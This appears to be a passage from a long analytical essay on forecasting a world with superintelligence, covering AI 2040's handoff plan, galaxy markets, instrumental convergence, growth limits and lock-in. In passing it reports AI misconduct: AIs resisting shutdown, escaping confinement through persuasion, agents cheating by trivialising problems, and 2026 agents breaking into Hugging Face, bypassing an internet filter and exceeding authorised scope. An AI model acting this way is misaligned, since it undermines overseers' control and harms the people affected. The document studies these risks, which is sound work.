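Humans keep the policy layer, which covers ordinary decisions. An American president could still set taxes, for example, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Alexander defends the handoff by arguing that the remaining dangers, such as war or a broken treaty, come from humans doing bad things, and that a trustworthy AI with a veto could prevent them.

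The intelligence explosion follows soon after the handoff, but Alexander says this is only for narrative flow. If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, he would give them until 2100. AI Futures Project describes the effects that follow from Plan A as predictions. Alexander speaks only for himself, but if he is right about the timing, the date in the title was chosen partly for the story. That is a reason not to treat the time between handoff and superintelligence as a measured quantity.

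After 2040 the superintelligences solve whatever philosophical problems have solutions, predict what they can about the future, and advise governments on how to settle space. The forecast could have stopped there, since the author who defends handoff on the Alignment Forum thinks the AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of these problems. The epilogue goes further because the team wanted to show concretely what solutions might look like. Its rules for dividing up space therefore illustrate what wise AIs might recommend, and a flaw in one rule wouldn't necessarily make the handoff a mistake.

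But the whole ending then depends on the AIs' judgement. The same author calls the difficulty of building philosophically competent AIs a big concern and wishes the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The team's most detailed treatment of the subject, a supplement on alignment, assumes Plan C, under which developers would have far less time. Plan A relies mostly on having more time. Many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for many years, and the author hopes they would make progress on the problem.

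More time may not be enough, because philosophical competence is harder to check than most other abilities. An engineer can test whether a bridge designed by an AI stands up, but people have no similar test for an AI's conclusion that a certain kind of digital mind cannot suffer. They may be inclined to trust that conclusion because the AI was right about engineering. An AI could also be perfectly loyal to its owner and still give bad answers to such questions. The handoff ending needs both loyalty and good judgement, and *AI 2040* offers much more on loyalty.

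Handoff also leaves some decisions with humans, who must choose what the AIs will value before handing anything over. Alexander expects that each country will either give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. He also expects the AIs to then settle their conflicts through bargaining too complex for humans to follow. How much each side gets could depend on how many AIs and chips it controls when the bargaining starts. If so, people would have a strong reason to compete for AIs and chips before the handoff, when the story most depends on their cooperation.

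Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on the rights of digital beings and the legal framework for property claims in space, two of the issues that a handoff would postpone. Early rules need not be final, but they could reduce the gains to whoever has the most power when superintelligence arrives.

### A detailed world after superintelligence

The epilogue of *AI 2040* and its supplement on space governance set out such a legal framework in detail. Every person receives a claim to resources in space and may sell it. According to *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, universal rights apply everywhere, and one version of the plan reserves 10% of the resources for people who have behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers a waiting period before anyone can sell, and distributing the resources gradually,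 with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

The Space Governance Plan has much weaker support than the economic forecasts in the same project. AI Futures Project used a model to calculate growth in the 2030s, but its website lists the plan under "Speculative Analysis". According to Astral Codex Ten, the team also kept this material out of the main text because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

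#### The bans on torture and slavery

The plan lets people live much as they like on their share of space but forbids torture and slavery. According to the supplement, an advanced superintelligence may have to reflect carefully before it can say exactly what these words cover. One open question is what counts as a negative experience, for digital minds as well as humans. A commenter on the Alignment Forum welcomed this admission but thought it created problems for the rest of the scenario. Another argued that the two bans were poorly defined and would be nowhere near sufficient even with better definitions.

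Defenders can reply that the AIs will work out the definitions, but then people depend on the AIs' judgement for protection, and the written ban adds little until the AIs have finished. If the AIs turn out to be bad at philosophy, the ban would help little, because nobody would know how to apply it to the hard cases. This concrete ending looks more secure than a bare handoff, but both rely on the AIs' judgement for their security.

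#### Beliefs that never change

The second commenter also objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, who might waste most of their share's potential value even if they tortured nobody. A defender of the plan answered that the obvious alternative was an all-out contest between ideologies for control of the future, which the best ideology might not win. The defender noted that people once fought wars over religion, and that agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other arrangements. The defender also doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years, or even a few hundred.

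This reply assumes that beliefs drift over time, but a believer with a capable AI might be able to stop the drift, which is the worry about lock-in from the same discussion. The defender expected lock-in to affect few people, because it would take both religious orthodoxy and unusually strategic thinking about superintelligence. The critic answered that it would take no strategy, because among billions of believers somebody would try it and others would follow.

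The critic's argument is more damaging because it undercuts the historical evidence. Religious beliefs changed over the past thousand years among people who could not make their own beliefs, or their children's, permanent, so that history is weak evidence about people who could. Still, the critic has shown only that the practice would probably begin. How far it would spread is unknown, and it could be limited by the defender's proposed rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some understanding of what they are giving up. Another proposal, a right to leave any community, would help dissenters but not a person whose AI had removed the wish to leave.

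The critic preferred coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The defender liked the idea but couldn't explain it in a paragraph that an ordinary reader would accept as fair, which was one of Plan A's aims. One attempt was a promise to warn people before they did anything they would certainly regret. The critic replied that CEV was meant to shape the world according to people's later wishes, and that a warning was only one way to do that.

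The defender also noted that a version of you that had thought for a thousand years might have become so strange that you would not want it to decide for you. The defender therefore suggested that an AI could simulate many such future selves, ask how they would help you as you are now, and act only where they agreed. This might prevent one odd line of thought from deciding your fate, but it assumes that the AI has the philosophical competence to simulate the selves faithfully and to know how much agreement is enough.

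#### The market in galaxies

The right to sell has drawn two opposing criticisms. One commenter on the Alignment Forum doubts that most people would be able to sell at all, because each person would own, in expectation, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* raises the concern that far too many people would sell. It compares the plan with the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet collapse, in which ordinary Russians received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

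A shortage of money would not by itself keep ownership widespread. If most people cared little about distant galaxies, the price would fall until the available money could buy nearly all of them. The outcome depends on the lowest price people would accept, and nobody has data on that. The Russian comparison may be too pessimistic, because the sellers in *AI 2040* would be far richer. According to Astral Codex Ten, each citizen would receive a yearly payment of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Few people would have to sell a galaxy to cover their living expenses, though many might still sell one because they saw no use for it.

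Unequal wealth could have large consequences even if everyone stayed rich by present standards. *Contra* points out that 1,000 galaxies hold about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one, energy that could keep a mind running. Someone with one galaxy might therefore die about 1,000 times sooner than someone with 1,000, because of how wealth happened to be distributed when AGI arrived. *Contra* still ranks the future in Plan A among the best 5% of those its author expects, and objects only to treating this part of it as acceptable. A commenter on the post expects the rich to use their property to change the laws in their favour, so the inequality would keep growing. Other critics doubt that property rights would survive the transition to superintelligence.

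The inequality could also do harm before anyone owns a galaxy. If people believe that their wealth when AGI arrives will fix their place forever, they have a reason to take reckless risks and to fight any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement acknowledges this danger. *Contra* argues that the epilogue encourages such behaviour anyway, and that the reserve for altruists would help little because people would find ways to fake altruism. Readers in government might also forget that the poor in this story are rich by today's standards, and remember only that experts found a permanent underclass tolerable.

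The post proposes two remedies. The first is to forbid people to sell or mortgage their shares, as many countries forbid the sale of organs. This would prevent concentration through sales but also block trades that benefit both sides. The second is to distribute only the resources within 1,000 light-years now and leave each more distant shell to a later contest or civic process, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds. One reader objected that people could clone themselves to claim a larger share of the later rounds. The author suggested counting all of a person's clones as one owner, and thought that rules on universal rights could stop people from forcing their other descendants to share their goals. An AI with good judgement would still have to decide when a copy had become a different person.

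## What can be reasoned about a world with superintelligence

Anyone who writes rules for selling galaxies assumes that people today can reason usefully about a world run by minds far better than their own. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought this was impossible. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

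He argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what would happen, while natural selection has to test each change on living animals. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argued, leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. He could offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two later. Singularity in this sense means a limit on understanding, whereas in the growth equations it means a date at which a curve becomes vertical. Ord uses the word only in the mathematical sense and notes that futurists often give it an almost mystical undertone.

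Vinge didn't follow his own rule. In the same essay, he predicts that bans on advanced AI would fail because the advantages of automation are so great that somebody else would take them. He predicts that confinement would fail too, since an AI that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually think of "helpful advice" that led to its escape. He even expects a world of superhuman minds to have niches for human-level ones.

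In a two-week email discussion among futurists, Vernor Vinge defended a narrower claim than before, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He enjoyed speculating about what would come afterwards, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the narrower claim reduced the singularity to the idea that big changes will come when superhumans arrive. Vinge's new claim is easier to defend, but forecasters can't use it to determine which questions have become unanswerable.

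Hal Finney, another participant, concluded that humans might predict simple aspects of superhuman behaviour while missing nearly everything else. He drew on the common claim that humans would understand a superhuman mind as little as insects understand humans. A butterfly's instincts contain a rough model of the world, in which large animals are dangerous, and the model works well enough on humans. Lice and cockroaches thrive among people without understanding anything about them.

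A third participant, Damien Sullivan, imagined people dissolving into a soup of shared thinking abilities while an economist recorded only a modest rise in national output. The economist's model would still work in such a world, even though a novelist could no longer write about it, so whether prediction fails depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

### Predicting the result without the moves

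Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who also took part in that discussion, later in effect answered Vinge in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He supposes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov is playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves. If he tried, he would pick the move that looked best to him, whichever player's turn it was. But he can still predict that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

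His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns and doesn't need to know where the trip starts, but he can confidently predict that it will end at the airport. He can do this without working out the route, whereas an astronomer predicting a planet's position has to calculate each intermediate position or use a formula that would also give those positions.

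This works because the passenger knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route to the airport and knows the city. All of this is harder to know about a superintelligence. Its goal may be unknown, and a forecaster who knows only that an AI is very capable can't tell what outcome it will bring about, just as a passenger can't tell where a car is going from the driver's skill alone. The two endings of *AI 2027* differ so much largely because their AIs have different goals.

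Forecasters also lack the kind of evidence of skill that Kasparov's long public record against strong opponents provided, because no superintelligence exists yet. They assume its skill when they define it, and can then only ask what such skill would achieve. That also depends on what it knows about its surroundings. Anyone can read the complete rules of chess, but many facts about cells, economies or other AIs can be learned only by experiment.

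The chess prediction also depends on one player being stronger than the other. If two players are equally strong, a forecaster can't tell who will win from knowing that both want to. Forecasters would have the same problem with several superintelligences whose goals conflict. Even a correct prediction may be very vague, since "Kasparov wins" is consistent with an enormous number of final positions. "The AI gets what it wants" is even vaguer unless the forecaster specifies what the AI wants.

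It is also hard to say what a superintelligence could do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, consider whether anyone can predict its abilities. They count a system as ASI only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. Such a system would still be limited by the speed of light, the energy needed for computation and the time taken by experiments it couldn't simulate.

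These limits are rarely enough to answer practical questions. No computer could search every possible game of chess, so ASI will not play provably perfect chess, but existing programs already beat every human by using good approximations. To rule out a cure for ageing, a forecaster would have to show that the problem is hard and also has no good approximate solution. For many problems, the only way to find out how good an approximation can be is to look for one and test it. Genewein and colleagues therefore rely more on measured trends, which become very uncertain when extended far beyond existing systems.

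### Goals that serve almost any purpose

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) make philosophical arguments that are meant to hold even when an AI's goal is unknown. Both assume an agent that has a lasting goal and plans well. Whatever its goal, such an agent will usually achieve more of it by continuing to exist, keeping the same goal, becoming more capable and gaining resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means, or instruments.

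An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use more chips and electricity, and neither can finish if someone switches it off. A forecaster can therefore expect both to seek resources and resist shutdown without knowing which one will exist. This provides part of what Yudkowsky's passenger needed, because it suggests what an AI will seek along the way even when its final goal is unknown.

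The argument's premise can fail, because a capable AI need not pursue a lasting goal. Genewein and colleagues discuss "oracles", which only answer questions, and "myopic" systems, which care only about immediate results. They also describe an agent that seeks knowledge above all. Such an agent might avoid irreversible changes because they would destroy things it could study. It might also cooperate readily, since two agents can share a fact without either losing it. Other researchers have designed agents that would accept correction or be indifferent to interruption. These designs are mainly theoretical, and nobody has turned them into guarantees for the largest AI systems.

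Some of the exceptions are also weaker than they look. An oracle whose only aim is to predict accurately could benefit from making the world more predictable or steering its users towards easy questions. Companies have reason to want AI that acts by itself, because human supervision is slow and expensive. The premise could therefore hold even if safer designs were available.

An AI that wants resources might still not take them from people. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills humanity when it needs their land. But Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so an AI that already had factories throughout the solar system would gain very little by removing people from Earth. Even a slight preference for keeping humans alive might outweigh that gain. The gain would be far larger for an AI whose factories were all still on Earth, and a forecaster can't tell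 from instrumental convergence alone which of these AIs to imagine.

Experiments with present-day AI don't show complete convergence either. Genewein and colleagues report a case study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents then denounced the cheating, tried to warn the organisers and staged a boycott. These agents were not superintelligent, and most of what they knew came from human writing. Still, some cheated and others objected when given the same task and opportunity, so a forecaster can't assume that every agent will take the most direct route to a goal.

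### Competition and selection

A forecaster can also ask which agents will come to control the most, regardless of what most agents want. This argument requires several competitors that behave differently and pass their behaviour on to successors or copies. Those whose behaviour helps them grow faster or gain more power will control a growing share, whatever the others prefer.

Suppose one group of AIs reinvests everything it produces and doubles its resources every year. The others spend some of what they produce on things they enjoy, so their resources double every two years. If the first group starts with only 1% of the total, it catches up with the rest after about 13 years and holds 91% after 20. Someone who surveyed the AIs at the start would have a poor idea of what the typical one would be like two decades later.

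Hanson used competition to describe a whole society in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that engineers would learn to scan human brains and run them as software before they built any other human-level AI. He called these emulated people "ems". If an em lawyer earns more than its computer costs to run, somebody can profit by running another copy. Copying continues until pay falls to roughly the cost of the hardware, so most ems earn just enough to exist and spend much of their time working. Most ems are copies of a small number of humans whose emulations are especially productive. Hanson expected the em economy to double about once a month.

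AI has since developed mainly through systems trained on data, not brain scans. This undermines many details in the book, because Hanson relied on what psychologists and economists know about humans, which applies only if the workers have human minds. His argument about wages still applies, since it requires only capable workers that are cheap to copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They add that the savings would be smaller if most useful work required newer and larger models, as it might in cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders keep raising their spending.

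The same logic applies to competition between states. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, has argued that states tend to survive and expand if they adopt technologies that increase their wealth and power, and lose influence if they refuse. Genewein and colleagues use his argument to explain why attempts to slow AI down might fail, even if everyone would be better off with more restraint. Vinge had made much the same point about laws against AI.

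This reasoning fails if competition stops. One power could defeat all the others, or rivals could agree to limits and enforce them, as the United States and China do in *AI 2040*. The reasoning would also fail if competitors could defend what they own without growing, because a slow group would then keep its resources even as its share shrank. The effects of competition also take time. The fast group in the example above starts to dominate only after more than a decade, so an agreement in the first few years could prevent it.

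Even where competition continues, it may favour more than one kind of society. AIs can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn, which could favour huge collectives of near-identical minds. Specialisation might instead favour markets of very different AIs. Genewein and colleagues consider both plausible, so a forecaster who is sure that the most efficient organisation will win still has to work out which kind that is.

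### Physical limits on growth

Physical limits apply to an AI whatever its goals and however many rivals it has. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses these limits to estimate how fast an economy could grow without human workers. He concludes from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

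*AI Industrial Takeoff*, the first part of his more technical series, explains the method. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other industry. A steel mill needs ore, electricity and machines, and making the machines takes more steel. If AI and robots supply all the labour, the main constraint on growth is how quickly this network of factories, mines and power stations can produce a second copy of itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each $100 of equipment makes $90 of new equipment in a year, while $20 of the old equipment wears out. The stock then grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months.

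In Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder argues that output would double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He doesn't regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier. He expects an economy growing this fast to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. It makes little sense to pay extra for a power station that will last fifty years if it will be a tiny part of the total within five.

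Binder calculates how fast the machinery would allow an economy to grow, but people might prevent such fast growth. A forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder for Forethought thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder answers such doubts partly with a selection argument, which is that competition makes it hard for any country to stay with slow growth. His forecast therefore depends on rivalry between countries, although his maximum growth rate does not.

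Others dispute the growth rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* expects an intelligence explosion and much faster scientific progress, but forecasts economic growth orders of magnitude lower than explosive-growth theorists do. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, does forecast explosive growth and expects it to speed up over time, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before their growth rate doubles. One reader objected that it might significantly underestimate how long a solar-powered factory takes to copy itself, because building new solar panels uses energy. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy needed to make another, the number of panels can't double in less than about eight months, even if nothing else limits production.

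#### A bound from sunlight

Energy also limits how long rapid growth can last on Earth. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* put the world's primary energy use in 2023 at about 620 exajoules. That is an average of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts.

Satellite measurements imply that Earth absorbs around 120,000 TW of sunlight. Greg Kopp and Judith Lean reported in 2011 that sunlight at Earth's distance from the Sun delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with an area of about 127.5 trillion square metres, so it intercepts roughly 173,500 TW. NASA's satellite measurements show that clouds, ice and other surfaces reflect about 30% of this, and the planet absorbs the rest.

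This is 6,000 times present energy use. The number of doublings, n, needed to reach it is given by

20 × 2^n = 120,000

n = log₂(6,000) ≈ 12.6

If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the limit in less than 13 years. Slower growth would take much longer:

| Growth of energy use | Time to reach 120,000 TW |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 7.5 months, about as fast as the economy in *AI 2027* | 8 years |
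| Doubles every year, as output does in Binder's estimate | 12.6 years |
| Doubles every 3 years | 38 years |
| Grows by 2.3% a year | About 380 years |

The last row uses a growth rate of 2.3% a year. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that energy use rising at this rate grows tenfold each century, as Vinding reports in *The future of growth*. The first three rows assume that energy use rises in step with output. If factories became more efficient, output could double more times before reaching the limit.

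The bound lets a forecaster rule out some scenarios. A solar-powered economy on Earth can't double its energy use every year for two decades, because it would then need about 175 times as much energy as Earth absorbs from the sun. This conclusion doesn't depend on accurate figures. Capturing only a tenth of the sunlight would bring the limit 3.3 doublings earlier, and a limit ten times higher would delay it by the same amount.

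Fusion power would remove the dependence on sunlight, but almost all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. If fusion supplied 12,000 TW, a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would add about 24 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, about six times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. To keep Earth habitable, a civilisation would have to stop increasing its energy use well before 12.6 doublings, or move its industry off the planet.

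The limit is much higher in space. The sun's total output is about 380 trillion trillion watts, roughly 44 doublings above present energy use. Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits expansion. The volume that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

We can't infer from this when yearly doubling would start, whether it would start at all, or what the energy would be used for. The same 120,000 TW could support a flourishing civilisation or an economy with no people in it. But there may be time for competition to transform the world before growth on Earth stops. If the two groups of AIs in the earlier example divided today's 20 TW between them and kept growing at their own speeds, their combined energy use would reach the limit after about 19 years. By then the group that reinvested everything would have 88% of the energy.

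### Frictions after AGI

Progress could stop long before it reached any physical limit. Genewein and colleagues describe seven frictions that might slow or halt the path from AGI to ASI. They pair each with something that could offset it:

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training data | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that need less data |
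| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, more efficient systems, new infrastructure |
| Limits of current methods | Large neural networks never reach AGI | New methods, which AI could help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world, large groups of AIs |
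| Evaluation | Nobody can measure or reward general ability beyond the human level | AI-generated tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on AI | Economic and military rivalry |

The claim that research gets harder over time has the best historical data. Economists have estimated that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold each year, so a company could have 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year. They suspect that the growing difficulty of research will slow progress only slightly once AIs can do research well. But AI researchers still have to wait for experiments, and adding more researchers won't speed up a slow chemical reaction.

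Small differences in growth rates can decide whether advances speed up or slow down. If AI increases research effort by 50% a year while the effort needed for each advance rises by 40% a year, then after ten years advances come twice as often as at the start. If the effort needed rises by 60% instead, they come about half as often. These two cases would be hard to tell apart from early measurements, and both rates could change over the ten years.

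The abstraction barrier is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern AI could do if its training data contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They find it very unlikely that the system would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. AI's rapid progress on tests today might come from mastering ideas that humans already have. If AI has to discover new concepts by observing the world, progress could slow to the speed of ordinary experiments.

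That thought experiment is weaker than it seems, because no human of that time could have reached general relativity alone either. It took generations of scientists building on one another's work. A fair test would use many copies of the AI and give them instruments and time to exchange results. Genewein and colleagues accept that large groups of AIs might exceed human abilities even if no single AI did.

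Difficulty in evaluating AI could interrupt this progress even with plenty of computing power. AI improves in part because developers can tell good answers from bad ones. Above the human level, they would have nobody to compare it with, and a group of AIs could learn to satisfy a faulty test instead of becoming more capable. A forecaster who assumes that AI will keep improving itself also assumes that someone will find a reliable way to measure improvement.

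Genewein and colleagues give no probabilities for any of the seven frictions and treat the size of each as an open question, so a forecaster can't derive a specific delay, such as five years, from the table. The table does give a reason to treat AGI and ASI as separate events and to include scenarios with a long gap between them. Cheap AI labour could still transform the economy during such a gap.

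### Lock-in

Physical limits and frictions limit how far and how fast the world could change. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) examines whether change could stop. It argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions change partly because their members die, forget, reinterpret the rules and disagree with their predecessors. Software removes several of these causes. An institution run by AIs could store an exact copy of its founding values, along with minds that understood what the founders meant. It could consult those minds about new cases and restore an earlier version of any AI whose goals had begun to drift.

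Exact copies could last so long because the institution could use them to correct each other. Suppose that each copy of an instruction has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy would survive for about 1,000 years on average. With five copies, the institution could compare them every year and restore the majority version. The instruction would be lost only if at least three copies became corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 100 million years. A few more copies would extend this far beyond the present age of the universe.

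This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all five contained the same design flaw, or an attacker could change them all at once, extra copies would help very little. Preserving the words is easier than preserving what they mean in situations the founders never imagined. The argument therefore depends on AIs that reliably pursue the goals they are given. If nobody learns to build such AIs, whoever tries to lock in a set of values could end up locking in something else.

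The institution also has to defeat its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it and gave it the means to defend itself. Their argument is about what is possible, and leaves open whether anyone would want such an institution or could get the others to agree to it. Powerful people may value the freedom to change their minds. They could also use the same technology to protect elections or open debate, which would lock in a procedure but not its results.

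William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, weakened the requirement in his 2025 work on persistent path dependence. An event matters in the long run if it permanently changes the odds of what comes later, even if it doesn't settle the future for good. For example, the first settlers of a distant star system might be able to defend it against all later arrivals, so the rules for the first round of settlement could have permanent effects even without a world government. This version covers more cases than complete lock-in, but it is harder to test, since a forecaster has to show that an early advantage would last and not fade as most advantages in history have.

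Selection and lock-in lead to opposite expectations about whether the values people hold when superintelligence arrives will last. If competition continues, those values may matter little, because faster-growing rivals will replace the people who hold them, unless one institution ends the competition first, in which case the values could last as long as it does. Once growth had used up the available energy and technology had stopped improving, a newcomer would have few ways to overtake an established power, so whatever arrangement existed at that point might be very hard to dislodge.

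## Responses and side effects that scenarios omit

The arrangement that exists when growth stops will depend on how people, companies and AI systems respond along the way, and scenario forecasts leave out many of these responses. Scenarios written by choosing a plausible next event at each step tend to include too few surprising events. Eli Lifland gives an example in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a forecaster who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include it, although the chance that it happens at least once in 30 months is about 60%. Lifland thinks his team should perhaps have added more such events, but any particular one would have been unlikely, and critics would have singled it out.

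In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, researcher Max Harms calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth". Tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could all interrupt it. He argues that surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up, so a scenario that omits them will usually show AI advancing too fast.

Some events that scenarios omit, such as a war over Taiwan, could happen whatever AI companies do. Others are responses to AI itself and become more likely as the scenario progresses. These responses are harder to allow for than random interruptions because their size depends on how fast AI improves, which the forecast is meant to predict. They are also awkward to add once the scenario is written. Lifland recalls that as publication approached, the team could see the gap between American companies narrowing, but kept a single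 leader because such a large change would have affected the whole scenario.

### Public and political backlash

*AI 2027* does include public anger. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. A year later, an employee quits OpenBrain and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. But the protest changes nothing, and Congress and the courts are too slow to intervene. The leak matters mainly because it pressures the committee that votes on Agent-4. Gatlen, who wrote a long online response to the scenario, complains that its politicians and chief executives seem immune to bad publicity. He adds that the 2028 election campaign might have effects the story leaves out.

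A backlash could slow AI. If workers lose their jobs or an AI causes an accident, candidates might promise restrictions, and new laws might limit the construction of data centres. Companies would then have less computing power for experiments, so the superhuman coder would arrive later. The delay would also leave more time to notice a misaligned AI, making the slowdown ending more likely relative to the race ending.

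In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that if events move as fast as the scenario describes, neither a grassroots campaign nor a safety law could keep up. Safety would then depend on company insiders, including ordinary employees who might revolt. He assumes a takeoff of about a year, but Lifland's median for the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence is two years. Lifland also gives roughly a one in five chance that it takes more than ten years, which would include at least two presidential elections.

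The story's single leader, OpenBrain, keeps its best AI secret for months, so most people underestimate it. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably narrow the gap between what companies have and what they release, so voters would see more capable systems earlier. Harms doubts that this would turn them against AI. He expects most people to find reasons to think AI will never be any good or will never change much, and many to later treat it as a friend or romantic partner. He can't see why OpenBrain is so unpopular in the story. Gatlen and Harms both find the story too orderly, but they would change its treatment of public opinion in opposite directions.

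A backlash in only one country could also do harm. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, observes that American voters of both parties dislike AI, while the Chinese public is far more positive about it. In *AI 2027*, China is only a few months behind, so American restrictions that caused a six-month delay could give China the lead. The scenario's slowdown ending works only because an American company has a few months to spare.

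### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 offer a first test of who responds to dangerous AI and how strongly. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

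OpenAI paused training of its top AI models in late September after an agent in a training run slipped past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

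Employees also wrote a letter that year, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

*AI 2027* anticipated some of these responses better than others:

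| Event in 2026 | Nearest counterpart in *AI 2027* | What the story lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after its agents break into another company | A committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 | A pause this early, before AI can do all the research |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public | A delay mainly for safety; OpenBrain wants to concentrate on its own research |
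| Anthropic pauses some training | None | An American rival close enough to matter |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Somebody quits and leaks a memo | Employees acting together |
| White House accord | Extra security rules in OpenBrain's military contract | A joint promise by several companies |

These events support Alexander's view that insiders would decide. The companies paused after incidents and internal tests, and no law or election forced them to. Alexander also expected AI to frighten people through hacking before it frightened them through biological weapons. Harms expected people in power to learn to ignore ambiguous alarms, yet leaders at two companies changed course. But Harms was describing late 2027, when he expects fiercer competition.

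None of this shows that AI progress in general has slowed. If a company pauses for two weeks and then resumes at its old speed, its later milestones move back by about two weeks. The trend changes only if the speed itself falls, for instance because every later training run needs tighter controls. The amount of progress lost to a pause also depends on when it happens. By September 2027 in the story, AI research runs at 50 times its ordinary pace, so a two-week pause would lose about two years of ordinary progress. A company that accepted a pause in 2026, when it would lose far less progress, might well refuse one then.

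### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the world will absorb AI over decades, much as it absorbed electricity. Factories gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after owners rearranged their buildings, machines and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals.

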